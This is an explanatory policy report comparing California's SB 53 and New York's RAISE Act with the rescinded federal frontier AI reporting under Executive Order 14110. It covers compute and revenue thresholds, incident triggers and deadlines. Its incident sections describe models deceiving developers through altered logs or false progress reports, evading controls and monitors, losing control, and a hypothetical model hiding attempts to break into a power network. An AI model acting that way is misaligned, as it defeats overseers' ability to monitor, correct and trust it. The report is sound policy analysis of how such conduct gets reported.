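# Can California and New York AI safety reporting replace the US federal reporting that was rescinded?

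## What the federal government was told about frontier AI, and what it learns now

Frontier AI reporting means telling a government what the most capable AI models can do, how their developers train and secure them, and what has gone wrong with them. A few US companies build these models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They train and test a model, and often use it internally, before they sell access to it, so they learn of new abilities before any official does.

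For just under fifteen months, an executive order (a president's written instruction to federal agencies) required the largest AI developers to report to the US Department of Commerce, until President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Congress has not replaced it, and the main legal duties to report now come from states, above all California and New York. Whether the state duties make up for the federal one depends on what the US government now learns about the most capable models, including unreleased ones, and how soon, compared with what it learned under the order.

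### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports "on an ongoing basis" from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. "Dual-use" meant that the model performed well, or that someone could easily modify it to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition also required at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output.

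Nobody can be sure how capable a model is until it exists, so the order based its working threshold on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A developer can estimate this before training begins. A common rule of thumb is about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros).

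That figure, 10^26, was the order's threshold until Commerce set its own technical conditions. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order also required anyone who owned a large computing cluster to disclose its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, were connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, it would pass 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, but such a cluster could still produce a reportable model in a matter of weeks, which explains why the order covered clusters as well as models.

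Compute is only a proxy for a model's ability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by California's governor, called such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to keep a way to revise the number or replace the measure. The federal order allowed for revision by requiring Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.

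A covered company owed the government information on its training activities, planned ones as well as current ones, and on the physical and digital security around them. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights and how it protected them, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model, together with an account of its safety measures. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency for measurement and technical standards, was to write guidance for those tests. Until then the order named the subjects itself:

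- help that would make it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of ways to exploit them
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that a model could replicate or spread itself.

An honest report under those headings would have shown many of the jumps in capability that worry officials today, but the list did not include how far a model can speed up AI research itself.

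The legal basis for the reporting was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President secure supplies for national defense. Under the Act, the President may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect a company's books and premises, and take sworn testimony. Because the Act concerns defense supply, Commerce had to explain why it covered AI companies' red-team results. It did so in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and security software were building AI into their products, Commerce said, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable and secure enough for military use. It added that the government needed to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use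 the same models to develop weapons. The first reason is ordinary supply planning, but the second is closer to public safety and requires a broader reading of the Act.

### The 2024 Commerce proposal and the rescission

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that also runs export controls, was responsible for collecting the reports. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, Boak (2024) reported the start of the scheme in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

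The order called for continuing information, which a single survey could not provide, so on September 11, 2024 the bureau proposed a rule for regular reporting. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it had developed a model or cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so in the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing to report would have to affirm that. A company that dropped below the thresholds would keep filing until it had made seven quarterly reports without a change. All the information reported would be confidential under the Defense Production Act.

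Under the proposed timetable, officials would have known in advance that a bigger model was coming, because a large training run planned for the spring would have appeared in a report the previous autumn or winter. But if testers discovered an unexpected ability in the first week of a quarter, the routine schedule would not have required the company to report it until the quarter's end. Answers to follow-up questions could have taken another month, so a four-month delay is a plausible worst case. The bureau could have used the Act's wider powers to ask sooner, but only if it already had a reason to ask.

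The bureau took comments until October 11, 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, recorded that November that the rule "has not been enacted or otherwise finalized". The new president revoked the underlying executive order on January 20, 2025, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code. It was one entry in a long list of revocations. The proposed rule was meant to carry out section 4.2 of the revoked order, so it no longer had a purpose. It is unclear whether the bureau ever formally withdrew the proposal.

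In practice, the federal reporting that states might replace consisted of one compulsory survey and a design for quarterly reports that never started. The design was good in several respects, and it is a fair standard for judging the state laws. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, which a president cannot repeal. As long as Congress keeps the Act's information-gathering power in force, a later president could try to use it to require reports again.

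### What Washington learns in December 2026

No federal law or order now places a general duty on developers to report on their frontier models. The government gets most of its information about these models through agreements with developers.

The most productive agreements are those with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first ones in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated the terms of both to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined under new agreements on May 5, 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put speed first.

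CAISI's testing is in one respect better than a written report, because government evaluators run the model themselves. They had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can see what a model can do as well as what the finished product refuses to do. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. If a new model is far better than the last one at finding software flaws, federal officials are most likely to learn of it through this testing.

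But the companies take part voluntarily. NIST's announcement mentions no deadline for developers to submit models and no duty to alert the government when an internal test gives a startling result. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency or cover every frontier company. Five companies now take part, up from two, but Meta is still not one of them.

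By November 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name follows a September 29 order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" in official use. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. This arrangement may still improve the government's visibility into frontier AI, because an alarming test result could reach the White House faster. It could also mean that political staff decide what happens to that result.

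The federal government can also learn about a model by intervening directly when it causes alarm. The main example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that raised national security concerns in 2026. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites the response to Mythos as evidence that the federal government will take the lead whenever such concerns become serious. The Congressional Research Service also records that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. It names neither the model nor the legal power behind the demand, so this may or may not be the same episode. Either way, the required suspension shows that the federal government can act forcefully on a single model. But intervention is not a reporting channel, because officials have to know about a capability before they can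 react to it, and their reaction to one model doesn't oblige developers to tell them about the next.

The administration then built a more regular arrangement. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which agencies set up a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations. A model that scores above a classified line becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier outline had allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The signed order expressly rules out any licensing or preclearance requirement.

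Little is public about how the White House's voluntary AI testing framework works. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalized the framework, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date. Stanciuc (2026) confirmed in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the tests concern hacking. The text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

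The government can be informed even when the public is not, and developers cannot train their models to a classified benchmark. The design has more serious limits. The test measures cyber ability, so a leap in biology or in automated AI research would not by itself make a model "covered". The 30-day period ends when a model is released to partners, so it might never start for a model that a company keeps for its own use. The Congressional Research Service adds that major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers,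 which do not depend on the developers for money, act as independent assessors.

Another White House arrangement gives the federal government almost nothing to read. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with the President, as did OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe its voluntary steps: internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditor's reports. The published description does not include sending those reports to an agency. The President called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means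 of enforcement. According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. If Congress did so, the audits, which are now company documents, could become valuable evidence.

In early October the President also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Such a group could act quickly on a warning, but the announcement did not require any developer to send it one.

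### The state laws and their terms

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold taken from the old federal definition. The count includes the original training run and any later training by the developer, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same threshold. Neither state's definition depends, as the federal one did, on whether the model is good at dangerous tasks. Both laws place the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which they define by revenue.

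Danger comes in through a different term, "catastrophic risk", on which most of the reporting duties depend. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. "Work" here covers developing, storing, using and deploying the model. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of three things:

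- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute then excludes a model's output if people can already get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model working together with other software if the model itself did not contribute materially.

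This definition covers possible disasters and does not directly address capability. A developer might find that its new model can do in a day what its previous one could not do at all. That capability gain, however large, becomes a matter of catastrophic risk only when somebody, in practice usually the developer, judges that it could foreseeably lead to one of the listed kinds of incident on the required scale. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report the test results themselves, so officials could have formed their own judgment.

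California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the legislature rewrote it in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. Between them, the state laws create four channels for information about frontier AI. Developers must report critical safety incidents, defined as four kinds of event, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in California and to an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York. Large developers must also send confidential summaries, normally every quarter, of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. They must publish a safety framework, and a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Employees who disclose a serious danger have legal protection. The California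 study by Bommasani and colleagues had recommended most of these measures in June 2025.

### Five questions for a substitute

A state channel can replace the federal one without copying it, but it must do the same job of reporting sudden jumps in AI capability to a government that can act on them. Five questions test whether a channel does this, and the old federal reporting requirement failed at least one of them.

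1. **Does a capability gain alone trigger a report?** A jump can happen with no accident, no theft and no victim. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting should turn on whatever would most change officials' understanding of the risk, including signs of advanced ability in biology or cyber operations. A gain set off nothing by itself under Executive Order 14110 either, but test results were due for every covered model, so it would have surfaced eventually.

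2. **Does the report come before release?** Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and the versions inside a company to be more capable than those on sale. A report that waits for the public launch may arrive after the most important use has begun. The 2024 proposal looked six months ahead. Executive Order 14409 offers up to 30 days before a release to partners, if the developer agrees.

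3. **Is it detailed and checkable?** A date and a short summary cannot tell an official whether a model has crossed some threshold or a tester has had a lucky afternoon. The Defense Production Act allowed inspections and sworn testimony, and CAISI can run the model. A state agency that can only read what the company has written is in a weaker position than either.

4. **Does it reach officials who can act on it?** On national security, Arnold and Llerena write, states will often lack "the resources, expertise, and political legitimacy" to intervene. When somebody had to make Anthropic suspend access to a model, it was the federal government that did so. The old reports went straight to a federal department. A state report is useful for the same purpose only if the state may pass it on and does so in time.

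5. **Is the duty legally secure?** Here the federal scheme failed outright, since one signature ended it. The voluntary arrangements of 2026 are no firmer, because a company can leave them and a president can drop them. A state statute is harder to undo from inside the state, but Congress can displace it, and a House draft of June 2026, reported by Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, would do that for a time.

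## Which developers and models the state laws cover

A company must file reports under SB 53 or the RAISE Act only if it has trained a large enough model, and it must file most of them only if it also has enough revenue.

### The compute test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), like New York's law, counts later training toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. A model may therefore be below the threshold after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns by predicting text, and cross it during reinforcement learning. For example, 7 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning total 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the model. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning totals only 9 × 10^25 and is not a frontier model, however capable it is. If the developer later adds 2 × 10^25 operations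 to improve it, the updated version is covered because the earlier training still counts.

A company also becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing power. This status does not require it to tell anyone that training has begun, whereas the 2024 Commerce proposal would have required it to do so.

SB 53's coverage of distilled and fine-tuned models is less clear. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, which passes on some of the larger model's ability. SB 53 does not mention the larger model's training, so on a plain reading only the small model's own computing operations count. A company that fine-tunes another company's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power the company itself uses or intends to use.

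### The revenue test and the duties that follow

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its owner. The revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, therefore counts toward Google DeepMind's total.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's guide to the amended New York law, finds the same two tests there. The two states also divide the duties in nearly the same way:

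| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer |
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer |
| Respect protections for whistleblowers | Any frontier developer | None in the Act |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | Large only | Large only |
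| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large only | Large only |
| Send the state internal-use risk summaries | Large only | Large only |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts, and help pay for the state's oversight | None in the Act | Large only |

The basic transparency report contains little more than a release date, contact details and intended uses. Almost all the information an official could use to assess a model's abilities comes from requirements that apply only to large developers. SB 53's civil penalty also applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report a critical safety incident but faces no civil penalty under the Act if it doesn't.

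California does not publish a list of covered companies. Judging by their models and sales, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all appear to be large frontier developers. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold, which helps xAI qualify because its group includes the social network X. Microsoft and Amazon easily pass the revenue test, but their status depends on how much computing power they have used for their own models. Investing in a developer or renting data centers to one does not make a company a developer.

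New York should make it clearer in 2027 which developers are covered. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services must publish a list of those that have filed. A company missing from the list might not be covered or might not have complied, but people would at least know to ask.

Companies that only build products on other firms' models fall outside both laws, as do developers whose models all stay under 10^26 operations. Laboratories with rich investors and few customers are more worrying. One could raise $5 billion, sell nothing, and train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations for its own research. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, because money from investors is not revenue. It would not have to send the state any risk summaries, and it would not have to publish a transparency report until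 it released the model. If the model were far better than anything on the market, the state would have no routine way to find out.

The revenue threshold also applies with a delay, so a company that passes $500 million in February becomes a large developer the following January. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million, and its sponsors raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis (2025).

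The older text of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer by computing rather than revenue, so it could have covered the laboratory in the example. Much of the commentary from December 2025 describes that older text rather than the current law. It often gives the old thresholds and the old maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which are ten times the present figures.

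### Where the laws apply

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such condition, and Morrison Foerster concludes that the law may therefore apply outside California.

The difference hardly matters for a publicly released chatbot, since New Yorkers can use it, but it could matter a great deal for an unreleased model. If engineers in San Francisco train a model and use it on servers in Texas, it may have no connection with New York. It would have one if staff in a New York office used it in their work, as they might well do at a company with offices in both states. Unlike New York's law, California's statute does not, on its face, make coverage of internal models depend on such details.

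SB 53's wording could also cover foreign developers. Alibaba, for example, has far more than $500 million in revenue, so it would be a large frontier developer if it trained a model above the law's compute threshold. It is unclear whether California could enforce the duties against foreign developers, because the state's courts generally presume that a statute does not govern conduct entirely outside California unless the legislature clearly intended it to.

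New York's law exempts accredited universities doing academic research and Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California's SB 53 has no academic exemption, but it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Secrecy terms in a defense contract might create such a conflict. The agency that signed the contract would probably know about the model already, though other parts of the government might not.

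The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing California's SB 53, describes the Illinois law as inspired by California's. A third such law makes developers accountable to another state, but it would widen coverage only if its definitions included models or companies that the other two laws miss.

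### Capable models under the threshold

The California Legislature intended SB 53 to track "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems" while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. It added in its findings that models behind the frontier might eventually need separate legislation. SB 53's approach works if the most advanced models also take the most computing power.

Anthropic has given a reason to doubt that. In December 2026, its chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases considerably less (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

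That figure apparently includes reinforcement learning, which the state laws count. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on X that the figure includes training after the first stage. If so, Anthropic's count is close to the statutory one, though it may differ in details such as how it treats a model that Anthropic built by continuing to train an older one.

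Anthropic itself probably remains a frontier developer. "Most" implies that some models used more, and a commenter on the same post, Vladimir Nesov, thought that these probably included its largest, Mythos and Fable. A single model above the threshold is enough to make the company a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. But the main reporting duties concern frontier models, so a Claude model under the threshold would fall outside them:

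- Anthropic could release the model without a transparency report.
- It would not have to report a critical safety incident involving that model. SB 53 encourages such reports but does not require them.
- Its internal-use risk summaries could leave the model out.

Anthropic may well choose to document these models anyway, as it did before the law existed, but this would be voluntary, much like developers' agreements with the federal government. SB 53's whistleblower provisions are broader. They refer to foundation models in general, so an employee of a frontier developer could be protected when disclosing a danger from a model of any size.

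This gap matters less if sudden gains appear first in the largest models, because officials could still hear about them before smaller models reach the same level. Nesov, an outsider, guessed that Anthropic's next big model would take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, fifteen times the threshold, so the gap might not include the models that matter most.

But large gains can also come from reinforcement learning on a model of modest size. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. After pretraining, they were almost equally good at predicting text, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic as telling the writer Ethan Mollick that Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 model. So at least one substantial improvement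 happened entirely below the present threshold.

Better methods also reduce the computing power that a given ability requires. Nesov supposed that Fable 5.0 had taken 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer techniques were about three times as efficient. A developer could then match it with 10^26 operations, just outside the definition of a frontier model, which requires more than 10^26. His inputs are guesses, but as methods improve, more capable models fall below any fixed threshold.

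Outsiders also have trouble telling which models are covered. Nesov had estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train. After the disclosure, he concluded that several of them were probably under 10^26. A state official relying on his earlier estimate would have expected transparency reports that the law did not require.

### Who can change the definitions

The federal order would have missed the same models at first, but the Commerce Department could have changed the threshold without a vote in Congress. An earlier version of SB 53 gave California's attorney general a similar power to change, by regulation, which developers the bill covered. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill's sponsors replaced that power with an annual report to the legislature.

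The state's Department of Technology writes that report. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, it must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether a company can tell in advance whether the law will cover it, and whether anyone besides the company can verify the answer. Outside verification now looks especially important. The department accepted public comments only until June 1, 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, but its duty to assess recent developments would allow it to consider the new figures. It can only recommend a change, which the legislature would have to pass.

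Lowering the threshold is the simplest option, but David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30, 2026 to a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that it would burden smaller developers and was about one-hundredth of the level of leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27. Kaplan's disclosure four days later suggests that many leading models are much closer to 10^25 than he claimed. The concern about cost also applies less to the state laws, because their revenue test already exempts small companies from the heaviest duties.

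Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan doubts that SB 53 is working even where it applies. She chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, which is responsible for the law. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, seven months after the law took effect, she said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark does not show that companies are breaking the law, since much of what they send to the state is confidential. She also said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, understood her to mean the level of threat that requires an incident report. If she meant computing power, she was making the much larger claim that the law covered no existing model when it passed.

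In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent safety testing both during training and after release. If "all" includes developers of models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the compute threshold would matter much less.

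## What triggers an incident report, how fast it is due and what it contains

Incident reports are meant to be the fastest state channel, because a developer must report a critical safety incident within days of learning about it. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature wrote that such reports let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" and threaten the public. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a very similar finding. But the definitions of an incident in both laws are much narrower than that purpose.

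### Three kinds of incident that require harm

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events. New York now uses the same four, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amended RAISE Act. Three of the four apply only if harm has occurred.

One trigger is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out of the company's systems), if it results in death or bodily injury. A minor injury to one person is enough. The developer would need evidence of the break-in, which it might find in its access logs, and evidence that the break-in led to the injury. The link to the injury could be very hard to establish, because a thief can run a copied model on private servers for months without the developer seeing anything it does. Financial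 loss doesn't count here. If a gang used a stolen model to take $900 million from banks and hurt nobody, no report would be due, because the loss would also fall short of the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk.

Another trigger is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Read plainly, this requires a disaster on the statutory scale, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in property damage. A looser reading would also cover an attack that killed ten people but could easily have killed hundreds, because the harm still came from a catastrophic risk. The text does not settle which reading is right, so a cautious company would report such an attack. The company would need casualty or damage figures, and evidence that the model did one of the things listed in the definition of catastrophic risk and contributed materially to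 the harm.

The third is loss of control of a frontier model, again causing death or bodily injury. SB 53 does not define "loss of control". A model that keeps operating after its developer has tried to stop it would surely qualify. It is less clear whether an agent (a model that acts on computer systems by itself) qualifies if it goes beyond its instructions but staff could still switch it off. Damage to computers or bank accounts is not enough here either, so an incident like the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 would meet this trigger only if it caused death or bodily injury.

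### Deception of the developer

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if six conditions are met. Officials could get a warning before any harm only under this category, because it does not require a victim.

1. **The model is a frontier model.** The developer's own records of training compute would show this.

2. **It uses deceptive techniques.** The law does not define these. Altered logs, code disguised as something harmless, or a false progress report would be good evidence, especially if the model's written reasoning contradicts what it told staff. An honest mistake, such as wrongly reporting that a program works, would not be enough.

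3. **It uses them against the developer.** A model that misleads a customer or a stranger does not qualify unless it also deceives the company that built it.

4. **It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.** Controls include limits on network access, steps that need human approval, and the means of shutting a model down. The evidence would be a record of the model getting past a particular control or monitor, with the deception helping it to do so. A model that lies only to get a better score on a task has deceived its developer, but it may not have subverted any control.

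5. **This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.** Developers often build artificial situations to find out whether a model will deceive them, and bad behavior in such a test is not reportable. The exclusion is narrower than it looks, though. A test of coding or hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception of the developer, so deception that turns up there could still count. A test plan written beforehand would be the best evidence of what the evaluation was for.

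6. **The manner of it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.** The developer has to connect the behavior to a foreseeable disaster on the statutory scale. Suppose that a model hid its activity from a monitor while breaking into a real power company's network, and that earlier tests had shown it could damage such networks. That would probably satisfy the condition.

The sixth condition is the hardest to apply because the law sets no baseline for "increased" and no threshold for "materially". The developer is the first to judge whether it is met, and in many cases could defend a decision not to report.

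### How the triggers became narrower

The bill was broader in the summer of 2025. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, sets out the earlier text. Any unauthorized access to a foundation model's weights was reportable, even if no one was injured. Loss of control was reportable if it cost someone money or property. Deception of the developer was reportable even if it did not demonstrate any increase in catastrophic risk.

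Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, also agreed in July to add a fifth category. A developer would have had to report when a model first reached a threshold for dangerous capability or catastrophic risk in its own safety protocol, so a capability gain alone could have triggered a report. The committee had noticed that companies already used such thresholds. Google had written that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

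The bill as amended on September 5 no longer contained the fifth category. The changes that summer were large enough for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection to hear the bill again on September 11, as CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) records. In its analysis for that hearing, the committee explained that amendments had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, partly by limiting some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". Its list of changes does not mention the fifth category. The finding about advanced capabilities was added between July and September, so the bill lost the trigger that would have best served its newly stated purpose of alerting the government to new capabilities.

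New York narrowed its law in much the same way. Under an early bill text from the New York State Senate, an incident was reportable if it was of a listed kind and gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The original Act's triggers included theft or escape of model weights, critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a model, according to the National Law Review. None of these required an injury. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as DWT reports. The March 2026 amendments then replaced the Act's definitions with California's.

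### The deadlines

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of "discovering" it. New York kept the 72-hour deadline from its original Act. According to IRMI, which reproduces New York's reporting section almost word for word, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

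The starting point can matter as much as the length of the period. Take an imaginary large developer with offices in both states, after New York's law has come into force:

- At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer notices that a model has altered the logs of its own activity.
- At 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, the security team confirms that the alterations hid the model's attempts to break into a power company's network.
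- At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 15, a review committee formally decides that this was a critical safety incident.

| If the period starts on | New York report due | California report due |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 (altered logs) | March 4 | March 16 |
| March 4 (break-in attempts confirmed) | March 7 | March 19 |
| March 15 (formal decision) | March 18 | March 30 |

In New York the report is probably due on March 7. The facts known on March 4 support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, while the altered logs alone might have had an innocent explanation. The law does not state that the earlier starting point applies, but the reasonable-belief test would be pointless if a company could ignore it and wait for its own committee to decide.

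California's law has no such test. The company could argue that it had not "discovered" a critical safety incident until it judged that all six conditions were met, which would make March 30 its deadline. The attorney general could respond that the company knew everything important on March 4. In the worst case, Cal OES would hear about the incident 23 days after the New York office.

Both states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of finding that a critical safety incident could kill or badly hurt someone at any moment. If the security team learned on the morning of March 5 that the model had gained access to the controls of a substation supplying a hospital, the company would have until the morning of March 6 to call, for example, the police or the FBI. It would not have to call Cal OES or the New York office that quickly, because it could notify any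 authority with jurisdiction that suits the incident. The California committee reasoned that law enforcement could respond faster than the agency collecting the reports. It understood that the 15-day report would still be due afterwards.

The 24-hour rule has an odd gap because it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. If thieves have copied a model's weights and are about to use them to hurt people, nobody has been injured yet, so on a literal reading there is no incident and no deadline. Most companies would surely call the police anyway. The committee seems to have expected the rule to cover more. Its example of an urgent case was a developer detecting that its model had helped to develop a bioweapon, and an unreleased weapon has not yet harmed anyone. A court might rely on that example to read the rule more broadly, but a company's lawyers could reasonably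 follow the text.

### What a report contains

Developers file California reports through a secure online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Members of the public can use it too. Under both laws, the reporting form must cover four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
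- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

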